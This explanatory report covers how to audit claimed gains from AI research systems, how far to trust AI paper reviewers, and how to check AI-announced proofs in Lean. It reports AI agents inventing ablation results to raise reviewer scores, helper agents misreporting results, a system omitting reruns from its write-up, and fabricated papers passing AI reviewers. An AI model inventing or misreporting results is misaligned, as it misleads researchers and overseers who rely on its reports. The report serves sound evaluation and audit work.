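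The standard of success is also lower than in InnovationEval, which may explain much of the difference. A system in Scientist World succeeds if it beats the reproduced method by any margin, while Owen and Bye measured what share of a substantial gain the models achieved. A new method exactly as good as the old one would still come out ahead about half the time by luck, so the 74%, though well above that, should be compared with 50% rather than zero.

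The smaller scale of a task may also help a system beat the original method. One task replaces the full ImageNet collection of photographs with a version that has 50 categories. The original paper's method was not designed for this version, so a system could win by adjusting a few settings to suit it, without a new idea. That would be a real improvement on the task, but not evidence of a better method at full scale.

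Even a held-out test can't show whether a gain came from a better method or a lucky training run. Suppose a system trains the same model 20 times and keeps the best copy. That copy may really be better than average because it had a lucky start, in which case it will also do well on held-out data. But the method is no better than before, so the next person to use it can expect an average result. In Zeng and colleagues' terms, new test data corrects for the luck in σ² but not in τ². A gain in a study like Lu and colleagues' can therefore survive a held-out test and still disappear when someone repeats the training.

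The leaderboard scores in Scientist World are averages over the visible and held-out tests, so they can hide a loss on the held-out tests. A method that gained 4 points on the visible half and lost 2 on the held-out half would still show an average gain of 1. To tell whether an improvement holds, a reader needs the held-out score by itself.

### How to check a claimed gain

Papers often lack the information needed to rule out luck. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, read 90 studies of AI systems described as improving themselves. Researchers tested the final system on tasks that had played no part in selection in 60% of the studies, and repeated the whole improvement process at least twice and tested the outcomes in only 22%. In a separate hand-coded sample, the figures were lower, at 45% and 14%. An outsider will therefore usually have to ask for the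 missing evidence or produce it.

#### Asking for the number of runs

The count should include every run that could have supplied the reported result: failed ideas, repeated seeds, saved checkpoints, and alternative datasets or metrics. The run logs are better evidence than the system's own account, since Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

The formula for the best of many runs gives the gain to expect from luck, given the number of runs and their standard deviation. If nobody will disclose the number of runs, the formula can still estimate how many would produce the claimed gain by luck. If a paper claims a gain of 0.8 points and identical runs have a standard deviation of 0.5, about a dozen runs would be enough to produce it without any real improvement. A claimed gain of 3 points would be six standard deviations, which no realistic number of such runs could explain, so a reader would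 have reason to suspect the harness or the data.

Picking the best of several correlated runs, such as checkpoints from the same training run, inflates the result less than picking the best of the same number of independent runs. The formula therefore overestimates the false gain when runs are correlated, so its estimate can justify repeating the experiment but can't prove that the gain is false.

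#### Repeating with new seeds

The next step is to freeze the method and retrain both it and the baseline with new seeds. The new average must exclude the original winning run, because that run may have won by luck. Autonomous systems often skip this step. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes attempts at automated research that relied on single-seed experiments, without regard for statistical validity.

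Zeng and colleagues give the usual formula for the number of runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* at the 5% significance level, each method needs about

*N* = 15.7 × *s*² ÷ *d*²

runs, where *s* is the standard deviation of a single run. For a difference of 0.93 points and a standard deviation of 0.5, that is five runs each. For a difference of 0.3 points it is 44. On Terminal-Bench, where the noise is much larger, the median published margin of 3.4 points would take 23 runs per method. If that costs too much, the honest conclusion is that the experiment can't tell the two methods apart.

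#### Testing on data the system has not used

Repeating a run with new seeds doesn't reveal leaked test data, because every repetition benefits from the same leak. An auditor can check each place in the code that reads the test file. The auditor can also search for examples that occur in both the training and test sets, which would have exposed the overlap in Sakana's workshop paper. If the whole system is available, the auditor can use Luo and colleagues' second test, scrambling a known share of the test answers and running the system again. A score above the ceiling set by the scrambling means that the method had access to the answers or that the system changed the data.

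A fresh test set is the stronger check, as new input sizes were for the kernels. It should come from the conditions the announcement covers and give the system no feedback. How quickly repeated use spoils a test set is less certain. Chen and colleagues cite studies of ImageNet and of Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, in which repeated use did less harm than worst-case theory predicts. They also cite an experiment with self-improving systems in which up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under existing procedures were false, compared with none under a procedure that set a statistical limit on such errors.

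#### Tuning the baseline at equal cost

A gain can pass all these tests even if the new idea contributed nothing to it. The system may have tried many learning rates and training lengths for its own method and left the baseline at its default settings. In the earlier example, even if tuning had no effect, giving the new method 20 attempts and the baseline five would produce an expected lead of 0.35 points. If both methods get 20 attempts and the same selection rule, the expected lead from luck is zero.

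Ordinary tuning could plausibly produce similar gains, because most of what these systems produce combines familiar parts. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined the best solutions from 252 combinations of AI model and research task. A language model sorted them by type, and after a manual review only three, or 1.2%, still counted as novel. Most combined established techniques. Such a combination can be valuable, but its value is the improvement over what the old method would have achieved with the same computing time.

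Claims that a system has become better at research need an even stricter comparison. The earlier and later versions have to start from the same point with the same budget, because a later version that starts from an already improved program has an advantage unrelated to its research ability. Of the 26 studies in Chen and colleagues' survey that made such a claim, four included this comparison.

A fair comparison should match training time as well as the number of attempts. If a method takes twice as long to train, the baseline should also get twice as long. Matching training time was one of the adjustments that reduced Sol's share of the human gain from 35% to 15%.

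## How much weight to give a built-in AI reviewer

An automated reviewer needs only the finished paper and produces a score that is easy to quote, while rerunning an experiment or tracing a number takes code, run logs and computing time. Sakana AI wrote that The AI Scientist's reviewer seems to be "as reliable as human reviewers" at scoring new papers. That claim is based on how often the reviewer agrees with human decisions, which doesn't measure how often it notices that an experiment never took place.

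### How well the reviewer agrees with people

The reviewer in The AI Scientist runs on o4-mini. It reviews each paper five times with the same prompt, so the reviews differ only because the model's output is partly random. The same model then combines them in the role of area chair, the person at a conference who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. The prompt for this step includes instructions to be critical, find consensus and respect every reviewer's opinion. Combining five reviews reduces random variation, but it doesn't remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

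*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* compares the AI reviewer's verdicts with ICLR's decisions on two sets of papers. The first set has 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024. The second is from 2025, after the model's training data ends, so the model cannot have learned those decisions. The human baseline comes from a different conference, NeurIPS, where two committees separately judged the same papers in 2021. The paper treats one committee's decisions as correct and scores the other on how well it matches them.

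| | Second human committee | AI reviewer, 2017–2024 | AI reviewer, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Share of rejected papers it accepted | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Share of accepted papers it rejected | 52% | 17% | 17% |

People and the AI reviewer have about the same balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers judged correctly and the share of rejected papers judged correctly. But they make opposite errors. One human committee rejected half of the papers that the other accepted, while the AI reviewer accepted about half of the papers that the conference had rejected. The AI reviewer's error is worse for a reader who wants protection from bad results. A program that rejected every paper would also have been right on 65% of the older papers.

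A small change to the prompt or a different model can make the reviewer much stricter or more lenient. When the researchers told o4-mini to accept a paper if uncertain, it accepted 88% of the rejected papers. When they told it to reject if uncertain, it accepted 18%. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o accepted 3% of the rejected papers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 74%.

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes the first version of the reviewer, which used GPT-4o and agreed with the conference's decisions on 70% of 500 papers. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), Beel and colleagues gave it ten human-written papers, five of which people had accepted. It rejected nine and accepted only one, which people had rejected. Ten papers are too few for a reliable rate, but GPT-4o was also very strict in Sakana's later comparison, where it rejected 88% of the accepted papers.

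The AI reviewer also scored the three papers that Sakana sent to the ICLR workshop. With its usual prompt, it rated all three below the standard of a main conference. After the team adapted the prompt for a workshop, it accepted only the paper that the human reviewers accepted. This agreement counts as a success by the standard of the validation, even though most of that paper's test questions were also in the training data. Both the human reviewers and the program had read a text that stated the questions were not.

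The designers withheld the run logs so that the AI reviewer would work from the same material as a human reviewer. They suggest that adding the logs could improve the reviews.

### Invented experiments that raised the score

Miyai and colleagues published a risk report on their system, Jr. AI Scientist, in November 2025. The system had GPT-4o review each draft paper and a writing agent revise it in response, for three rounds. When a review called for more ablation studies, the agent often made some up and the review score rose, a form of reward hacking that exploits the reviewer instead of the evaluation harness.

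Miyai and colleagues state that current AI reviewers cannot detect invented results, because they read a paper's text and never compare it with the actual results. Even if every ablation in a paper were invented, the reviewer could not tell, and a person would have to open the result files to find out.

To stop the writing agent from inventing data or results, the team explicitly told it not to and gave it a clear, structured summary of every experiment that had been run. The summary was particularly important, because an agent without enough real results tended to invent some even when told not to. Two of the three papers the team selected for publication still described side experiments that had never taken place.

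The way the team chose its best papers is further evidence against relying on scores. DeepReviewer, a language model trained on human-like reviews, gave the system's 18 papers an average of 5.3 out of 10. A team member who knew the field then chose the best papers by reading the text, results and code. For one of the three starting papers, the team member chose a follow-up that scored 6 over others that scored 6.25 and 6.5. The higher-scoring follow-ups contained more invented numbers and claims.

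*AppliedScientist* (2026), which describes another system that revises papers after AI reviews, argues that a stronger research model cannot make such a loop reliable if the reviewer rewards the wrong changes. Its designers therefore withhold some reviews from the system and use them only for evaluation. This works like a held-out test and stops the system from tuning a paper to one reviewer's habits. But if the reviewer used for evaluation also reads only the text, an invented ablation can improve both reviewers' assessments.

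Some faults are hard to see even in an honest paper. One of Jr. AI Scientist's tasks was to tell images of known categories from images of unknown ones. The test program processed the two kinds in separate batches, and the system wrote code that adjusted each score using the statistics of its batch. Those statistics revealed which kind of image the batch contained, so accuracy rose even though recognition hadn't improved. Miyai and colleagues write that a human expert would spot the mistake immediately, and they expect it to persist as coding agents improve. A reviewer has to know how the test program groups the images to find it.

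### Papers with no experiments behind them

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested AI reviewers on entirely fabricated papers. GPT-5 wrote the papers on AI topics, using made-up data and six styles of presentation. It had no information about the reviewers and received no feedback from them.

Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed each paper, and the average of their overall scores determined whether it passed. To set realistic pass marks, the researchers first had the models review 200 real ICLR submissions. The stricter mark, 7 out of 10, was meant to match the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%. The looser mark, 6.67, was the lowest score at which a real submission had at least an even chance of being accepted by human reviewers.

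At the looser mark, the reviewers accepted between 49% and 82% of the fabricated papers, depending on the style. At the stricter mark, they accepted between 32% and 67%, which ranges from about the acceptance rate for real submissions to about twice that rate.

At least one of the three reviewers raised a concern about integrity in 31% to 52% of the papers, depending on the style. But these concerns often had little effect on the score. o4-mini, the model that The AI Scientist's reviewer uses, raised concerns about fewer than one paper in ten, and it still gave at least half of the papers it flagged a score good enough for acceptance. Anyone who sees only the final score misses these warnings.

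Jiang and colleagues also gave the models 50 real and 50 fabricated papers and asked directly whether each was fabricated. Accuracy ranged from 45% to 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. o3 did best, catching 82% of the fabricated papers but also flagging 45% of the real ones. When the fabrication check was added to the normal review, the reviews contained more concerns, but the acceptance rate at the stricter threshold rose from 28% to 44%.

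The 82% is the highest of twelve acceptance rates and comes from papers designed to impress, so it does not estimate how often ordinary AI research systems get invented results past a reviewer. No human reviewers read the fabricated papers, so the study cannot show that people would have done better. The three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at noticing implausible numbers, but even a stronger model would find nothing wrong with invented numbers that are plausible and agree with each other.

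### Auditors that read the files

The obvious remedy is to give the reviewer the evidence. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, access to logs and code raised an auditor's accuracy from 53.7% to 81.5%. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured the benefits of code, results and data separately. Dong registered the hypotheses and stopping rules before making any model calls, which made it harder to pick favourable results afterwards.

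The study checked work with ordinary programs that applied fixed rules, for example by tracing each number in a report to its source, and with a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra. For the first two jobs, GPT-5.6 Terra read programs that another company's model had written, or results computed with those programs. For the third, it read extracts from four public tables of physical-science data.

| Job | Auditor | Faulty items flagged | Clean items flagged |
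|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific code | Language model | 72.8% of 81 | 36.0% of 150 |
| Results that disagree between files | Fixed rules | 49 of 49 | 0 of 74 |
| Results that are wrong in every file | Fixed rules | 0 of 25 | 0 of 74 |
| Results that are wrong in every file | Language model | 23 of 25 | 12 of 74 |
| Data | Fixed rules | 92 of 140 | 0 of 140 |
| Data | Language model | 65 of 140 | 4 of 140 |
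| Data | Both together | 112 of 140 | 4 of 140 |

For code, the model read each program eight times and flagged any program it objected to at least once. With a single reading, it flagged 61.7% of the faulty programs and 19.8% of the correct ones. Each program carried out one step of a larger research problem. When the instructions presented the whole problem as the task, the model flagged 87.7% of the faulty programs but also 68.7% of the correct ones. A high hit rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate. Both rates are approximate because some of the benchmark's own tests reject correct solutions.

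In the results job, fixed rules that traced numbers caught every case in which the report, the results file and the run log disagreed, but they missed the other 25 cases, in which Dong had written the same wrong number into all three. The language model caught 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case the report gave 1,000 where the code should produce 1. In two of the 23, the model correctly flagged an error but got the arithmetic wrong. It also raised 12 flags on items meant to be clean, but 8 of those flags pointed to real defects that Dong had introduced by accident.

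The two auditors caught different faults in the data. The model flagged mixed-up units that the rules had missed, but it found none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows and none of the 20 with a shuffled column. Finding these faults requires comparing many rows, which an ordinary program does better.

Balanced accuracy was about 88% for the model on results that were wrong in every file, 89% for the two auditors together on data, and 68% for the model on code. *BadScientist* reported 45% to 67% for detecting fabrication from the text alone. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but access to the files seems to help more when the auditor can recompute a number or apply a clear rule than when it has to judge whether a program does the right thing.

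These rates may be too favourable for a real research project, because Dong's files were small and the faults in the results and data were planted. On ordinary programming tasks, eight readings caught only 30% of the faulty programs and flagged 16% of the correct ones. Those faulty programs had passed a set of visible tests, much as a spurious breakthrough has passed its system's evaluation harness. Dong also cites a benchmark in which the best models found 46.7% of real discrepancies between papers and their code.

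### Graders who knew the question

An auditor with all the files can confirm that a paper describes its experiments correctly without knowing whether those experiments answer the paper's question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had specialists judge this. In their "shadow evaluations", an agent works on the main question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

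They ran two such evaluations, based on papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has shifted from the expected data. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model fees, and additional GPU credit.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The literature reviews and engineering impressed them, and they found some minor results interesting. But one grader wrote that the results seemed to follow from choices made after the fact. The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

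The agents also had their drafts reviewed by a separate copy of the model, which read only the PDF and filled in a NeurIPS review form. In fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance, but its usual verdict, "Weak Reject", was a grade or two milder than the experts' verdicts. Among the outside AI tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, while the others were much more critical. Both agents gave the favourable verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

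The AI reviews contained many of the experts' criticisms. For example, both the expert and the AI reviewer noticed that the personas paper tested hand-picked traits. But the AI review listed this serious problem among many small ones. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again, although both had more than half of their model budget left.

These reviews look much better than those in *BadScientist*, but the evidence is limited. Both papers were bad, so, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, a reviewer that rejected everything would have done as well. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Even so, one extra point would not have got either paper accepted. A repeat of the second evaluation with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, and the AI reviewer again rejected the drafts.

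The logs contain five cases in which a helper agent invented or misreported a result. The main agent, which had instructions to check the helpers' work, caught all five before the final draft. It could do this because it had access to their work, which the reviewer with the PDF did not have.

A reviewer inside the system can also give higher scores than outside reviewers. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the internal AI reviewer gave five papers 5 out of 5 for how easily a reader could verify them. Two outside models, which read only the papers, averaged 4.3 and 2.8. The internal reviewer had also seen the records and earlier drafts, so leniency is only one possible explanation for its higher scores. The outside models also disagreed with each other, and on one paper the first asked for minor revisions while the second recommended rejection.

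### The case for automated reviewers

Most human reviewers also read only the text, and nobody expects them to rerun the experiments. *LLM-REVal* (2025) points out that people fabricate results too, and that a reviewer can rarely tell unless the paper contradicts itself. Many of the failures above are therefore common to peer review in general.

Human verdicts are also inconsistent. *APRES* (2026) reports that two NeurIPS committees disagreed on 23% of the papers they both reviewed in 2021, and that a similar experiment in 2014 found 25.9% disagreement. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), which used reviews of 26,731 submissions, independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. An AI reviewer that often disagrees with people may therefore be no less consistent than they are.

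AI reviewers can also write useful criticism. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists compared human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. The AI reviewers had access to each paper's source files and code, and to other literature. The scientists judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human one for 48.6% of the papers. However, all the AI reviewers made some incorrect criticisms.

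Quick screening is valuable when there is so much to read. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ICLR conference received 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews in 2026. An automated reviewer can point out a missing baseline or an unclear method within minutes, while the authors can still fix it. But the same paper uses a mathematical model to show how low-effort writing and low-effort reviewing could reinforce each other. If authors write for the reviewer and the extra papers push more reviewers towards quick judgements, careful research is rewarded less. The model describes a possible mechanism and is not a forecast.

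The defence is a convincing argument for using AI reviewers to comment on papers, but a much weaker one for using them to verify an AI research system's results. Human peer reviewers can work from the text because they normally assume that the authors ran the experiments they describe. When the paper comes from an AI research system, a reader also needs to check whether the system ran them.

### What an acceptance is worth

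The error rates for 2025 papers give a rough idea of how much a verdict from The AI Scientist's reviewer should change a reader's mind. It accepted 83% of the papers that the conference accepted and 52% of those it rejected. If 32% of a group of papers would get into the conference, then among those the reviewer accepts, the share is

(0.32 × 0.83) ÷ (0.32 × 0.83 + 0.68 × 0.52) = 43%.

Of the papers the AI reviewer rejects, 14% would get in. If only one paper in ten would get in overall, which may be closer to the truth for AI-written papers, the share is 15% among those it accepts and 4% among those it rejects. A rejection is therefore stronger evidence than an acceptance. These rates come from papers written by people, and *BadScientist* suggests that fluent AI-written papers may get past the reviewer more easily.

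The 43% is only the chance that a conference would accept the paper. An acceptance from the built-in reviewer is a reason to read the paper sooner, or to put it ahead of one that the same reviewer scored much lower. It does not show that the experiments took place or that the numbers match the logs. It also does not show that the result is new, because The AI Scientist's reviewer does not search the literature.

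Before giving a score weight, a reader should ask whether the system used the same reviewer to revise the paper, and how many drafts the reviewer scored. If the system revised the paper until the score rose, the score is no longer an independent test. Knowing the model, the prompt and the pass mark also helps, because changing any of them can reverse the verdict. If the reviewer read the code and logs, its builders should be able to say how often it misses planted faults and how often it flags sound work.

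The written comments are usually more useful than the score. After reading "The ablation study is insufficient", for example, a reader knows which result files to open. If the next draft includes a new ablation, the run log should contain a record of that experiment.

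## How to check an announced proof

A proof should be easier to audit than an experiment because the whole argument is on the page, so an auditor doesn't need to request run logs or vary seeds. If a proof is correct, it doesn't matter how many failed attempts came before it. But few people can follow a research-level proof, and a system that makes many attempts may well produce a wrong one that convinces its first readers. Builders therefore have language models and experts read the text, or have a proof assistant check a formal version of it.

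### Proofs that only readers had checked

First Proof is a set of ten research-level problems that mathematicians devised to test whether AI systems can write correct proofs. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company ran an unreleased model on all ten and posted its attempts on 14 February 2026. OpenAI initially believed its proof of the second problem was probably correct. By 20 February, after the organisers published their commentary and other mathematicians examined the proof, OpenAI had concluded that it was wrong. The company still gave five other proofs a high chance of being correct.

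OpenAI's staff used ChatGPT to help verify the proofs and consulted experts on some of them. For some problems, they used their own judgement to choose the best of several attempts. The company does not say which of these steps the second proof went through, and it describes the effort as a sprint that was less clean than a controlled evaluation. The organisers had the advantage of already knowing how to solve the problems they had set, which nobody has with an open problem.

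On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 unsolved problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them within 24 hours because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one manuscript, which invalidated a construction that the other two relied on. One of the withdrawn manuscripts, in algebraic geometry, has a folder name that includes the date 18 September. If the model finished the manuscript that day, OpenAI had it for more than two weeks before publishing it.

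The Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026) adds in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* that OpenAI attached an explanation of the flaw to each withdrawn paper and revised 14 other manuscripts. The revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and replaced an outdated citation. A spokesperson said OpenAI welcomed scrutiny from mathematicians and would withdraw any paper it could not repair.

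OpenAI warned in the repository's introduction that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release. About a third of the results came with formal proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Outsiders had to do much of the checking for the rest. An association of professional mathematicians complained that nobody had asked for this work and that publishing over 700 documents at once was a display of power. Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, shared its statement.

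### Why three withdrawals do not give an error rate

Within a day, readers had found errors in three of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4%. But the error rate should be based on the number of manuscripts people had read closely by then, which was surely far below 722. If specialists had read 30, for example, including the three bad ones, the rate would be 10%. Even that would be a poor estimate for the rest, because readers probably began with the most famous problems.

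The three withdrawals also came from a single mistake. The release has nearly two manuscripts per problem, and some build on others, so one error can invalidate several papers. Adding the 14 revised manuscripts would raise the figure to 2.4%, but would count an outdated citation the same as a failed proof.

Some errors take years to find and repair. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired argument grew to more than 500 pages. According to Quanta Magazine, a formal proof confirmed it in November 2026.

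Mathematicians' published papers contain errors too. The company Axiom Math reported finding 96 errors in 47 papers when it formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. All were minor and correctable. Many of the undiscovered errors in OpenAI's manuscripts may also be minor and correctable, so the share of manuscripts with an error could be much larger than the share OpenAI eventually has to withdraw.

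### What a proof assistant certifies

To check a theorem in Lean, someone writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in Lean's formal language. A small core program, the kernel, then tests whether every step follows from the earlier ones by Lean's rules, so it would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the definitions and the axioms, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it.

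An author can get around the kernel in two simple ways. The keyword "sorry" makes Lean accept a step without proof, and an added axiom lets the author assume whatever is missing. Both are easy to detect because a Lean command lists every axiom a theorem depends on and shows whether its proof uses "sorry". An ordinary proof needs at most three standard axioms.

People still have to compare the formal statement with the announced theorem, because if they differ, Lean has checked a proof of something else. They also have to compare the formal proof with the one in the paper. If only the proofs differ, the theorem is true but the printed argument may be wrong.

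### When the formal statement is a different theorem

A small slip can turn a hard problem into a trivial one. Paul Erdős and Ernst Straus conjectured that for every whole number *n* of at least 2, there are positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* such that

4/*n* = 1/*x* + 1/*y* + 1/*z*.

The Erdős–Straus conjecture says that for every whole number *n* ≥ 2, the equation 4/*n* = 1/*x* + 1/*y* + 1/*z* has a solution in positive whole numbers. For *n* = 5, one solution is 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Suppose an AI research system enters the equation in the proof checker Lean and declares all four letters to be natural numbers. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 4/5 and 1/2 both become 0. With *x* = *y* = *z* = 2, the equation for *n* = 5 becomes 0 = 0 + 0 + 0. The same choice works for every larger *n*, and the cases 2, 3 and 4 are easy to solve by hand. Lean would accept a proof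 of a few lines, and the formal statement would look almost exactly like the conjecture. To state the real problem, the system has to tell Lean to treat the numbers as fractions before dividing.

Such errors are common. In *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！*, the Chinese technology writer 梦晨 (2026) cites an audit of five widely used collections of Lean problems that produced 4,833 findings. The findings included statements with counterexamples, unsound axioms, and theorems that were true only because nothing satisfied their assumptions. All had passed Lean's checks.

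#### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

The same article describes an objection to one of ten results that OpenAI announced in early August 2026. OpenAI's account, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, is that an internal version of its Astra model found the results, people then wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model formalised the results afterwards. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems the model had failed to solve. The number of failures matters for judging the model's ability, but it doesn't affect whether the ten proofs are correct.

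One of the results refuted a conjecture that Alain Connes made around 1980. Mathematicians can build an algebra from a group, which is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, and different groups sometimes produce the same algebra. Connes conjectured that this could not happen for groups that met two conditions, called ICC and property (T). OpenAI's model constructed two different groups with the same algebra and proved in 37,000 lines of Lean that both met the two conditions.

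A day later, J. L. Nielsen of the University of Kansas argued that one of the groups met neither condition. ICC requires every element except the identity to have infinitely many conjugates. The conjugates of an element *x* are the elements *g*⁻¹*xg*, where *g* runs through the group, so an element that commutes with everything has only itself as a conjugate. Nielsen argued that the group contained such elements other than the identity, and that the Lean proof of ICC was about a transformed object that left them out.

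Nielsen suggested three possible explanations: the code might define property (T) wrongly, prove the conditions for only part of the group, or use a different group from the one in OpenAI's written description. If the final theorem states the conditions for the whole group, the second explanation is ruled out, because the kernel also checks the step from the part to the whole. If the third were true, the description would be wrong but the conjecture would still be refuted. The refutation would then fail only if the code wrongly defined property (T) or another term in the final statement. A specialist can check this by reading the definitions rather than all 37,000 lines.

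Nielsen also wrote the objections in Lean, and they compiled. Lean cannot prove both that a group meets a condition and that it does not, unless Lean has a bug or one side added a false axiom. So the two sets of code must describe different groups or define the condition differently. OpenAI's refutation stands until someone finds a wrong definition in its code.

### When the printed proof is a different proof

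On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, with a Lean version, that the equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. According to the company's account in Willison (2026), the agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

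In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the printed proof with the Lean code and found that they differed. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they take no position on whether the printed proof is correct. They argue that the Lean code does not verify the printed proof.

They illustrate the problem with a deliberately bad proof that

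*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The bad proof factorises *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong, since at *x* = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to write the bad argument in Lean, it produced a valid proof with the correct factors. Anyone who took the successful check as support for the original text would have been misled.

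A system searching for a formal proof uses the written proof as a guide and revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. The kernel does not compare the code with the written proof, so a system that runs into an error in the text will look for a way around it.

In the Navier–Stokes proof, one difference is that the paper states a stronger bound than the closest Lean theorem. The bound involves a function *F* on a two-dimensional surface and an operation *N*⁻¹, which undoes differentiation in a fixed direction. The paper limits the size of *N*⁻¹*F* and its first *m* derivatives by the size of *F* and its first *m* + 4 derivatives. The Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so a mathematician could not cite the Lean code for the paper's bound.

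In this case, the printed bound is easy to check by hand. Think of *F* as a sum of waves with frequencies *k*.

1. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of each wave falls at least as fast as |*k*|^−(*m*+4).
2. Taking *m* derivatives multiplies the size by at most |*k*|^*m*, up to a constant.
3. According to an earlier bound in the paper, *N*⁻¹ multiplies it by at most about |*k*|. That leaves |*k*|⁻³.
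4. In two dimensions, the number of frequencies of size about *r* grows in proportion to *r*. The total therefore behaves like the sum of *r* × *r*⁻³ = *r*⁻², which is finite.

The printed bound holds if the earlier one does. The Lean proof uses one more derivative than it needs, but this doesn't affect the main theorem.

The other difference is more substantial and concerns the proof that two solutions of the equations are the same. The paper bounds a certain integral using a standard theorem cited from the literature, while the Lean proof uses different inequalities and arrives at a different bound. Bastounis and colleagues found that the paper's bound does not simply follow from the one in Lean, so a mathematician has to read the printed argument to verify this step.

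The researchers looked for mismatches and described two, so their study does not show how common mismatches are. They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than deciding whether any given program will ever stop, so no algorithm can do it. This limits how reliable a general translator can be, but people can still compare a particular paper with its code. A language model can help. ChatGPT identified each of the two differences in just over three minutes when the researchers asked about the relevant part of the proof.

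### Machine-checked proofs that held

The Riemann hypothesis is proved. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean, found with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day, after several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and its shared mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes further computer checks by Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, which confirmed the result and a later version of the proof that has only 76,000 lines.

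Checkers could be confident so quickly because they did not have to read the 17 million lines. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. According to the hypothesis, every point where the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from a known series of exceptions. This takes only a few lines to state in Lean, and Mathlib already had a formal statement. A specialist can compare those lines and the definitions behind them with the textbook version, and Lean's kernel checks the proof itself.

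By September 2026, Anthropic's agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in some 13 million lines, and experts accepted the result. They were much less satisfied with a paper from Meta in May, which claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks but which Quanta Magazine describes as "riddled with errors". Systems improved over the summer, but the tasks also differed. A system formalising a textbook has to translate every definition and theorem faithfully and could misstate any of them, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem is a single sentence. Large projects can still succeed, and independent experts were satisfied with Axiom Math's formalisation of a huge open-source textbook on algebraic geometry.

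### Working through an announcement

An outsider should first check whether a formal proof exists and which theorem it proves. In the catalogue of OpenAI's October release, a badge marks groups of related papers that have a Lean formalisation. The 40 groups in theoretical computer science contain 73 papers, so a badge does not show that every paper in its group has one. The reader needs the name of the final theorem in the code. Anyone with Lean installed can then compile the code and list the axioms that theorem depends on.

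Next, the reader should ask who compared the formal statement with the original problem. The comparison is most useful if a specialist who did not work on the proof made it, and if the formal statement existed before the system started. If nobody has made the comparison, a specialist can usefully spend the first hour on it. The specialist should start with the final theorem and trace each term back to its definition, looking for division that rounds its result, missing conditions and assumptions that nothing can satisfy. Testing a definition on a familiar example exposes many mistakes. For instance, a definition of an ICC (infinite conjugacy class) group should reject any group with a non-identity element that commutes with every other element.

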